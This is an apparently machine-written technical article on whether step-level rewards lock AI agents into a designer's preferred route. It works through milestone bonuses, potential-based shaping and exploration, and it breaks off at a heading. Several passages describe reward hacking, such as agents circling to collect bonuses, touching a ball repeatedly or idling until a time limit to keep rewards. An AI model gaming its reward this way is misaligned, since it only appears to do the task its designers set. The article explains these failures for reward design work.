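# Does step-level feedback lock AI agents into the designer's preferred solution path?

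## What step-level feedback is and what lock-in would mean

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. For example, it might open a page or run a command, read the output and then act again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action. In a language-model agent, the model's numerical weights encode this rule. A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

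Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial. The agent attempts the task, a program or a person gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and training changes the weights to make actions that tended to go with high reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the learner gets the correct answer for each example. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds out only how much reward its own actions earned. It has to try actions whose value it doesn't yet know as well as repeat those that have worked, because an agent that only repeats may never find anything better.

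Step-level feedback is any score or reward attached to an intermediate step, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt. To score a step, a designer needs some idea of what a good step looks like, and that idea may reflect the designer's own way of solving the task. A route is a way of solving a task, so two trajectories that use the same approach but click in a different order take the same route. Lock-in occurs when step-level feedback causes the agent to end up on the designer's route even though another valid route is as good or better.

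Reinforcement learning researchers have long advised designers to reward the outcome they want and let the agent work out how to reach it. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Most designers who go against this advice have good reasons.

### Why designers score steps at all

An agent rewarded only for success gets very little information from each attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that agent attempts typically take 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The agent receives a single number at the end of the attempt, and working out which actions earned it is the credit assignment problem, a term that *Foundations of Large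 Language Models* (2025) traces to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, illustrates the difficulty. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58.

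Basic GRPO gives every token of an attempt that same advantage. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual situation for small models on hard problems, where correct solutions are hardly ever sampled. Outcome rewards also reinforce attempts that succeed by luck. For example, an agent that forgets to filter by month will still report the right monthly total for a shop that opened that month.

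Step scores address all of these problems, but accurate ones are hard to obtain. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats true labels for every step as the gold standard for credit assignment and notes that they require a human expert to evaluate each step of each trajectory or a formal verifier to check each inference. Scores that take less work to produce are approximations, which an agent can exploit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a tradeoff for the designer between sparse rewards, which hinder learning, and overly dense ones, which provoke reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted.

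A badly chosen step score would also close off the possibility of the agent finding new strategies by itself. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pipelines* that learning from outcomes lets a model discover strategies that no human demonstration contains. This is a claim about what can happen, not about how often it does.

### An example: the monthly sales total

Suppose an agent must report a shop's sales total for one month. The designer expects it to work through the shop's administration site in eight steps and pass three milestones: opening the orders page, filtering by month, and exporting. The agent reports the correct total in 70% of attempts on this route. Its permissions also allow it to query the shop's database, a route the designer has not foreseen. That route takes two steps, the query and the report, and succeeds in 90% of attempts. A correct total earns 1 and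 a wrong one earns 0. These numbers are invented.

The designer's list of milestones is a fixed decomposition, a breakdown of the task into ordered parts that is set before training and not changed during it. The list has no effect when the agent is trained on the outcome reward alone. Using the orders page earns an average reward of 0.7 and using the query earns 0.9, so an agent that has tried both often enough should come to prefer the query.

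### Three questions a step score can answer

A **validity score** records whether a step is correct and allowed, regardless of what it leads to. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for grade-school math. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step before it counted as correct. In the sales task, opening the orders page and writing a well-formed query are both valid steps.

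**Does the step raise the chance of success?** Here the score is a forecast. The same team also trained a model that labelled each step by whether the whole solution went on to reach the right answer, so a high score meant the solution would probably succeed. The two readings are easy to confuse because both go by the name "process reward model", the general term for a model that scores intermediate steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term for judgements of correctness and others for estimates of eventual success.

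**Does the step match the expected plan?** Here the score measures agreement with a reference. In the method of Deng and colleagues, a stronger model writes a solution, and the trained model is rewarded at each step for how closely the text of its action matches the reference action. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching elements and T is the combined length of the two texts. For example, two 30-element actions with 15 elements in common score 0.5. A database query has almost no text in common with "open the orders page", so it would score near zero however well it worked. But the method does not score the model's private reasoning, and in tests on competition mathematics it clearly beat both plain imitation and outcome-only training, so a model can learn a great deal from matching a plan.

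Only plan-matching specifies a route, but the other two can still favour one indirectly. Suppose a scheme adds 0.1 for each valid step. If every step on both routes passes the check, even in attempts that end with a wrong total, the orders page gets 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 on average and the query gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The longer, less reliable route gets the higher reward even though no step was marked wrongly. A forecast depends on which agent finishes the attempt. If the estimate comes from an agent that has hardly ever written a query, opening the database will get a low score because that agent usually fails from there.

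In practice, step-level feedback mixes these questions. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if its content was wrong or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it, which combines validity with a forecast. The annotators could also see a reference solution, and it seems likely that this sometimes pulled their judgement toward the reference method. The phone-operating agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learns from a language-model judge that rates each action +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushes the task off course. If the judge considers only one way of doing the task, it will rate an action as necessary when that plan requires it, even if the task could succeed without it.

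### Three ways lock-in can arise

**The reward ranks a worse route highest.** The reward of 0.1 per valid step is an example. Better exploration would not help, because an agent that learned perfectly would still choose the orders page. The main evidence comes from calculating each route's expected reward, including step scores, and comparing that ranking with the ranking by success rate. A training run can confirm the result. If the reward ranks the routes wrongly, an agent that starts out using the database query should drift back to the orders page as training continues under the same scheme.

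**The best route scores highest, but the agent never finds it in training.** The query earns the highest total reward, yet the training logs contain few queries or none, because early rewards drew the agent to the orders page before it had tried much else. Showing the agent a few successful queries can distinguish this case from a wrong ranking. If it keeps using them as training continues, the reward was sound and the problem was too little exploration. Blaming the step-level feedback also requires a run without it, from the same starting point, that does find the query, because outcome-only training can miss a rare route too.

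**The grader marks a valid step as wrong.** Here the scheme would work as intended if the scores were accurate. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse a common version from the training of screen-operating agents, where an action earns 1 if it matches the one action recorded in a demonstration and 0 otherwise. A 1 is reliable because the demonstrated action was valid, but a 0 can mean either a real mistake or a valid alternative. Penalising both equally pushes the policy to overfit the demonstrator's particular choice. Their formal analysis implies that an agent that always takes a valid action other than the demonstrated one scores zero on matching and can still complete every task.

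To show that a grader has this fault, someone has to check individual steps by other means, such as by running the query and comparing its result with a known total, or by asking a person who knows databases. They can then compare how often the grader rejects valid steps on and off the expected route, since a grader that rejects both equally often is noisy but not biased toward that route.

One fault can lead to another. If the grader rejects the query, the query may earn less reward than the orders page, or the agent may try it too rarely early in training for its 90% success rate to affect what the agent learns. It still matters which fault is present, because each needs a different repair. Resizing the rewards won't help if the agent never tries the query, and a grader that rejects the query will keep doing so however much the agent explores.

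### Why a drop in variety does not prove lock-in

Researchers often check whether a model's range of solutions has narrowed by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that has lost some of its ways of solving problems tends to do worse at large k because the extra attempts repeat one another.

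Pass@k can fall after training without step scores, so a fall after training with them doesn't by itself show lock-in. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, its pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed (37.3% to 37.7%), while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The fall was a net result, because during training the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts but stopped solving a larger number. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that a model trained only on outcomes ended up solving fewer of its own training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples.

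Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain why with a simplified mathematical model in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. In the model, two effects favor correct solutions that were already likely, and neither depends on the designer having a preferred plan. First, these solutions have a better chance of being sampled and therefore reinforced. Second, even if the training procedure had access to every correct solution, each would gain probability in proportion to its starting probability, so one that began at 20% would gain ten times as much as one that began at 2%.

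Pass@k is also a poor way to detect lost routes. An agent that uses only the orders page, with a 70% chance of success each time, has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.3^8, or about 99.99%, even though it has stopped using the query. An agent that switches entirely to the query also loses variety, but it gets better at its job.

The evidence therefore has to come from comparing two runs that start from the same model, use the same tasks and number of attempts, and differ only in whether the agent gets step-level feedback. Researchers then sort the trajectories by route and record the success rate of each route. If the outcome-only agent moves to the query and the step-scored agent stays on the orders page, the step scores are the likely cause. Getting the same result over several repetitions would strengthen that conclusion, because finding a rare route is partly luck. If both agents stay on the orders page,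 the comparison has not shown that the step scores do any harm.

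## Checkpoint bonuses and the potential-based alternative

In the simplest form of step-level feedback, the designer lists events that look like progress and adds a small bonus to the reward when each one happens. Researchers call this reward shaping when the bonuses are meant to speed up learning without changing the task. Whether they change the task depends largely on arithmetic that the designer can often do before training.

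### Bonuses the agent can collect again

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a classic failure. An agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away. It ended up riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward for about half of each lap and lost none during the rest. The learning algorithm had worked, but the reward scheme let the agent earn reward indefinitely by circling.

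Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a toy example in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each move in the right direction raises the reward for a forward move to +2, while a move back still gives −1. Going forward and back again yields +1, and an agent with no time limit can repeat that until its total exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the same problem for a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. It may vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score. Parr's remedy is that the extra rewards should add up to zero whenever the agent leaves a state and comes back to it.

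### Paying for each milestone once

The obvious fix is to give each bonus only once per attempt. The agent then gets no extra reward for repeating checkpoints, but the bonuses still favor some routes over others.

In the sales-total task, suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for each of the three milestones, and the agent always reaches all three on the designer's route through the orders page, even when it reports the wrong total. The average reward for that route is then 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The database query reaches none of the milestones, so its average reward is still 0.9. An agent that learned perfectly from these rewards would choose the orders page, even though it is less reliable.

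Withholding bonuses from failed attempts helps a little. If the agent collects them only when its total is correct, using the orders page earns 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12, which is still more than 0.9. The change raises the bonus size above which the ranking reverses from about 0.067 to about 0.095 per bonus.

The same sums work for any pair of routes. Let p be a route's success rate, B the total bonus the agent can expect on it, n its number of steps and c a cost per step, if the task has one. With success worth 1, the route's average score is p + B − cn. Write D for the designer's route and A for the alternative. If A is really the better route, the bonuses reverse the ranking when

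B_D − B_A > (p_A − p_D) + c(n_D − n_A).

The right-hand side is the alternative's true advantage, which is its extra reliability plus the step costs it saves. In the example without step costs, the condition is 0.6 > 0.2. When bonuses depend on success, a route instead scores p(1 + B) − cn. Without step costs, the reversal then happens when (1 + B_D)/(1 + B_A) > p_A/p_D. In the example, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is about 1.29, so the reversal still happens.

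On one reading of the condition, the total bonus sets how much reliability the agent will sacrifice to stay on the designer's route. With a total bonus of 0.6 and no step costs, the agent would choose an orders page that worked 35% of the time over a query that worked 94% of the time.

A step cost above about 0.067 per step would restore the right order here, because the query saves six steps. But a step cost is also step-level feedback, and it favors short routes. If the eight-step route had succeeded 90% of the time and the two-step route 70%, then with no bonuses, a cost above about 0.033 per step would have pushed the agent onto the less reliable route.

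Bonuses are harmless if both routes pass the same milestones, because they add the same amount to each. Small bonuses can also be safe. At 0.05 per milestone, the orders page earns 0.85, which is still less than the query earns. But to choose a safe size, the designer needs to know the success rate of an alternative they haven't thought of. If the shop's owner wants the exported file for its own sake, the export belongs in the outcome reward, and an agent that prefers the orders page because of it is doing the job properly.

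### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe whatever the alternative solution is. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces a similar result to work by Evan Porteus in 1975, but reinforcement learning researchers use the 1999 version.

The result concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, which for a language-model agent can include the whole transcript so far. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected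 sum of these weighted rewards.

The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for a step is then

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. By the theorem, adding F to the task's reward does not change the set of optimal policies. In Klassen's toy bicycle task, potentials that rise by 3 with each position make a forward move worth +2 and a backward move worth −4. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

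The quickest way to see why is to add up the extra rewards over a trajectory. With γ = 1 and three steps, they are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂). Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves Φ₃ − Φ₀. Mathematicians call this telescoping. With discounting, a trajectory of T steps from s₀ to s_T collects

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to the energy needed to move through a conservative force field, which depends only on where the path starts and ends. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) cannot favor one policy over another. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero over an infinite trajectory, so the total extra reward doesn't depend on what the agent does.

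The proof that Klassen presents goes through the Bellman equation. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

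Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the optimal values in the shaped task are the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. If one policy is worth 0.2 more than another before shaping, it is still worth 0.2 more afterwards. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies and the gaps between them, which is useful for language-model agents because they rarely reach an exact optimum.

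### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Extra rewards that are not differences of a potential will change the optimal policy for at least one combination of environment and task reward.

The query still scored highest with a bonus of 0.05 per milestone, even though the final score depends on which milestones the agent has passed. The converse only covers what can go wrong when the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions. With that knowledge, other forms of bonus can be safe. For example, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an extra reward does not change which actions are best in a continuing task if its expected value is the same for every action in every state, but the designer needs the transition probabilities to check this.

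Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who can rule out some transitions as impossible but knows nothing about the probabilities of the rest. They show that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition in discounted tasks that run indefinitely, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to each. For a software agent, this is like knowing which pages of a site link to which, but not how reliably each click or export works. A designer who has overlooked a route entirely knows even less, so the worst-case result applies rather well to lock-in, though it doesn't establish how often ordinary bonuses do damage.

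### Flags collected in order

A potential can count milestones, as in an example from the 1999 paper. An agent on a square grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. Each move earns a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The state includes the agent's position and the number of flags it has collected.

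As Klassen sets it out, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. This is a rough forecast of the cost still to come. There are five legs in all, n of them are done, and the 0.5 places the agent about halfway along the current one. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises to −14, −10, −6 and −2 as the agent picks up the flags. Each flag therefore brings an extra +4.

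To the agent, this looks just like a checkpoint bonus, but every attempt that finishes collects the same total, so the bonus can't favor one way of finishing over another. With a potential of 0 at the goal, the last step adds another 2, which brings the total to 4 × 4 + 2 = 18.

The flag task is in one respect an easy case for a fixed decomposition, because the task requires collecting the flags in order and so no valid route skips them. The cancellation matters in the sales-total task, where the milestones are only the designer's idea of how to proceed.

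### The sales total with a final repayment

Give each state in the sales-total task a potential of 0.2 for every milestone the agent has reached, and give the end of the attempt a potential of 0. Take γ = 1. On the orders-page route, four of the eight steps change the potential:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the orders page | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Filter by month | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
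| Export | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Report the total, ending the attempt | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

With the orders page, the agent earns the same three bonuses as before but loses them all when it reports, so it scores 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.7. The query never receives a bonus, so it scores 0.9 and wins by the true margin of 0.2.

With γ = 1, an ordinary milestone bonus of 0.2 for first reaching each milestone is the same as the potential-based scheme without the last row of the table. The preference for the designer's route comes entirely from letting the agent keep these bonuses. With γ below 1, the potential-based version also subtracts a small amount for every step the agent spends at a positive potential. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.6, for example, each step that makes no progress lowers the reward by 0.006.

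Although the extras always add up to zero, they change when the agent receives its reward, which helps a learning algorithm that gives credit step by step. Parr notes that the scheme has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. A good starting estimate reduces trial and error a lot, but a poor one can delay the discovery of a better route.

Potential-based milestone bonuses don't help some algorithms. Basic GRPO, for example, compares only the total rewards of whole attempts. When γ = 1 and the bonuses are fully subtracted by the end of each attempt, each total equals the outcome reward, so every advantage is the same as in outcome-only training. The potential-based form therefore removes both the risk of lock-in and the benefit of the milestones. If the milestones do speed up learning in basic GRPO, the designer should check whether the subtraction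 is missing.

### Where the potential has to be zero

The need to take back the bonus when an attempt ends is easy to miss because the theorem for endless tasks doesn't include this step. Grześ analyzed tasks that end, as an agent's attempts do. In these tasks, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N), where N is the number of steps, no longer vanishes, and its size depends on the state the agent's actions lead to.

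His counterexample has two goals, each one action away from a starting state with potential 0. The first goal has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. The second goal is better, but with shaping the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. Practical discount factors are nearly always far above that. At γ = 0.99, the first goal is worth 990 and the second 109.9.

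This doesn't contradict the original theorem. One can treat a task that ends as one that doesn't by letting the agent stay in its final state forever. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stayed in the first goal would lose 10 on every step (0.99 × 1000 − 1000), and the discounted sum of those losses would exactly cancel the 990 it gained on arrival. If training stops the attempt on arrival, the agent keeps the 990 because those losses never occur.

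Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but he explains in the 2017 paper that this fails because the difference in potential can occur one step earlier. In the sales-total task, for example, dropping the shaping reward from the reporting step removes the −0.6 and returns the score to 1.3.

His rule is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another attempt, that state can keep its usual potential.

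The rule also covers attempts that run out of time. If an agent had to repay its bonuses only when it submitted a report, it could reach all three milestones, idle until it hit the step limit, and keep 0.6. On a task where its best route succeeded half the time, that would be more than the 0.5 it would earn on average by finishing the job.

As an exception, Grześ shows that in a task without discounting that always ends in some goal, the goals may have a nonzero potential as long as it is the same for all of them. Klassen's bicycle has a potential of 9 at the goal, which does no harm because every attempt ends there. For an agent that can finish with a right answer, a wrong answer or a time-out, setting the potential to zero at every ending is easier to get right. For tasks of fixed length, *Reward Shaping* gets the same result by leaving the final potential as it is and subtracting it in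 the last period.

### Potentials that change during training

A milestone list that a designer writes before training may look mistaken halfway through, and a learned potential changes by design. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this needn't break the guarantee. They add the time to the potential:

F(s,t,s′,t′) = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t).

Here t is when the agent arrived in s and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The sum telescopes as before, because the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Their proof covers tasks that never end, and Grześ points out that his rule for tasks that do end also applies to potentials that change over time.

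The condition requires each step to subtract the potential the agent was credited with on reaching its current state, even if the designer has since changed that potential. Suppose the agent has just exported the file and holds a potential of 0.6. Before its next step, the designer decides that an export deserves more and raises the state's potential to 0.9. The next step must still subtract 0.6. If the program subtracts 0.9 instead, the agent permanently loses 0.3 for having taken that route.

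Devlin and Kudenko tested agents with random potentials that never settled and showed that an agent can still converge on the optimal policy. Many people had assumed that the potential must settle first. A designer can therefore revise a decomposition while the agent trains, even if the revision is wrong, as long as the bonuses are computed correctly from the changing potential.

### Rewards from language models in 2026

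Language models can now write reward functions, compare screenshots and estimate progress, so the designer doesn't have to do this by hand. Three papers from 2026 use them for shaping, but differ in how they treat the potential-based guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward code for small grid-world puzzles and revise it after short training runs. In one puzzle, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with revised rewards. But they state that the generated rewards need not be potential-based, and that a one-time milestone bonus "can still change trajectory preferences". They are more worried about bonuses given on every step, which can favor longer attempts, as the reward of 0.1 per valid step did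 in the sales-total task.

Their success with the key and the door is evidence that bonuses without a guarantee can be very useful. It is weak evidence about lock-in, because the door can't be opened without the key, so the milestones had no rival route to suppress. On another puzzle, where the agent has to get past lava, it succeeded 38.2% of the time with rewards that the model wrote in a single try and 64.4% of the time with no shaping. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 19 and 24 percentage points), and the figures don't show whether the rewards steered the agent away from a workable route or were bad in some other way.

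Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, claim the guarantee and design their scheme to meet its conditions. A small vision-language model looks at pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model learns a score from those choices, and the potential is that score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9. They set the potential to 0 in terminal states, citing Grześ, and keep improving the score during training, citing Devlin and Kudenko. After each update they recompute the shaping rewards of stored experience, so that each reward is the difference between two values from the same version of the potential.

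Capping the potential at 0.9 keeps the reward on the last step positive, because reaching the goal adds 1 and losing the accumulated potential subtracts at most 0.9. In the sales-total scheme, a correct report gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With six milestones at 0.2 each, it would get 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The theorem would still hold, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid the step that finishes the job.

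The implementer also has to treat an attempt that hits a time limit as ending in a terminal state, unless the learning algorithm uses an estimate of the reward that would have followed. With time limits handled this way, wrong judgements from the vision-language model can slow the agent's learning but can't make a worse policy optimal, so Müller and Kudenko can use a small, error-prone model.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that a language model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal. This doesn't hold for the algorithm the paper describes, in which the model writes a plan of subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is that score times a constant.

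Their proof assumes that the attempt runs forever, so the leftover term vanishes. But their algorithm stops when an episode terminates, and it has no rule that sets the potential to zero there. The leftover appears in their numerical check, a task with three states and γ = 0.9, where the best policy takes two steps to the end and is worth 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover, γ² times the final potential. Setting the final potential to zero would have given −0.1.

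All four potentials tried in the check preserved the optimal policy, but the task has only one ending, so the leftover could not favor one ending over another. Even in this task, the leftover can change the optimal policy. The paper's proposition allows any bounded potential, including one that is −3 at the final state and 0 at the others. With that potential, finishing is worth 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever is worth about −0.47, so the optimal policy is never to finish.

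A progress score is never negative, so in practice the more likely problem is the one Grześ described, where attempts end at unequal potentials. Suppose the language model scores progress on the monthly total against the designer's plan, giving 0.6 at the end of an orders-page attempt and 0 at the end of a query. With γ close to 1, the agent's reward is again about 1.3 for the orders page and 0.9 for the query.

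Another gap would remain even if attempts never ended. The potential depends on the current subgoal as well as the state, but the formula, γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g), uses the same subgoal in both terms. When the agent completes a subgoal, it gets credit for a high score on that subgoal, say 1. The next step subtracts the score on the new subgoal, which may be 0, instead of subtracting the 1. Every completed subgoal therefore leaves a bonus, and the scheme turns into the checkpoint rewards it was supposed to replace. The numerical check could not have caught this because its potentials depended only on the state.

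Those bonuses would reward the agent for following whatever plan the language model wrote. Hounwanou and colleagues tested the planner alone on 20 grid-world tasks. Its plans averaged eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in a reference plan written by hand. The matching counted shared words, so some of the 5.3 may be paraphrases, but an agent could still earn reward for many steps the task doesn't need. The fix is to use the new subgoal in the first term of the difference, γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g), and set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops.

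## Why the best route can stay undiscovered

If a designer applies potential-based shaping correctly, it doesn't change which policy is best. But training runs are finite, and what an agent learns depends on which actions it tries and how the algorithm responds to the results. A potential can affect both, so an agent may miss the database query even when the query earns the highest reward.

### A potential works like a set of first guesses

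Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what a potential does to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning moves the estimate by a fraction of its error, which is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

Take two learners. The first starts with estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second receives no shaping but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proves by induction that if both go through the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amounts. Before the first update, both changes are zero. Suppose they have been equal so far, and call the change ΔQ. The first learner's next error is

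r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)) − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a).

The second learner's error has the potentials inside the estimates:

r + γ max(Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)) − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s,a).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it can come out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The learners also behave alike, because in any state their estimates differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between one learner's estimates for different actions. One such rule is ε-greedy, which picks a random action a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

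Suppose each milestone in the sales-total task has a potential of 0.2, all other estimates start at 0, and each new estimate completely replaces the old one. When the agent first opens the orders page, its estimate for that action rises to 0.2. If it then tries the query once and reports the correct total, its estimate for reporting after a query rises to 1. Its estimate for making the query stays at 0, because the algorithm updated that estimate one step earlier, when the next state's estimated value was still 0. On the next attempt, the agent opens the orders page because 0.2 is more than 0. Trying the query once more would correct the estimate, but the agent will now do that only through random exploration. Without the potential, the estimates for both first steps would still be 0, and the agent would choose between them at random.

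The potential has delayed the discovery, and Wiewiora warns that such delays can be very long. When an agent has to reach a goal, value estimates that start too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. For example, if the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start, choosing at random would take about a million attempts on average. If its estimates start too high, the agent lowers its estimate for each action that turns out worse than expected and moves on to one it hasn't tried. In deterministic environments, this keeps the time polynomial.

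*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) supports this reading. It finds that potential-based shaping doesn't change how efficiently ε-greedy explores, and attributes the differences people see in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting estimates.

### Optimism and its costs

Some algorithms build optimism in. R-max, for example, learns a model of its environment and treats any action it has rarely tried as leading to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted shaping to algorithms of this type. As Grześ reports their condition, exploration stays optimistic if

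V*(s) ≤ Φ(s) for every state s,

where V*(s) is the expected reward from s under the best policy.

The milestone potential fails this test. If the agent can query the database at any point before it reports, V* is 0.9 throughout the attempt, while the potential is never more than 0.6 and is 0 on the query route. A designer who doesn't know the true values could set the potential to 1 everywhere except at the end, because no attempt can earn more than 1. That satisfies the condition but gives the agent no guidance. The designer can then lower the potential only in states that are certain to be bad, such as a locked account. So optimistic potentials are better for marking dead ends than for recommending a route.

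Too much optimism also wastes time. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learner the ideal potential, V*, on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned the task quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

Their explanation is based on the first update. If every estimate starts at Q_init, an action's estimate rises only when its shaped reward is more than (1 − γ)Q_init. When Q_init is too high, the estimates fall even for good actions, so the agent has to try everything. A poor action's estimate can rise above those of the untried actions if Q_init is too low, and the agent then repeats that action.

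Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct the mismatch. Adding b/(γ − 1) changes the reward for each non-final step by b, which should equal (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the task's ordinary reward per step. Multiplying the potential by a constant can't correct the mismatch in the same way, because a potential that is too large makes even the step into the goal look bad.

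The offset has a side effect when an attempt ends. With γ = 0.95, a reward of −1 per step and starting estimates of 0, the right b is 1 and the offset is −20. The potential has to return to zero at the end, so every ending adds 20 to the reward, even when the agent has only run out of time. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiment with these settings, some runs learned very quickly, while others kept going back to a square where the time limit had once ended an attempt. The best policy was still to reach the goal, and Müller and Kudenko expect that those runs would have found it eventually.

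### A running robot

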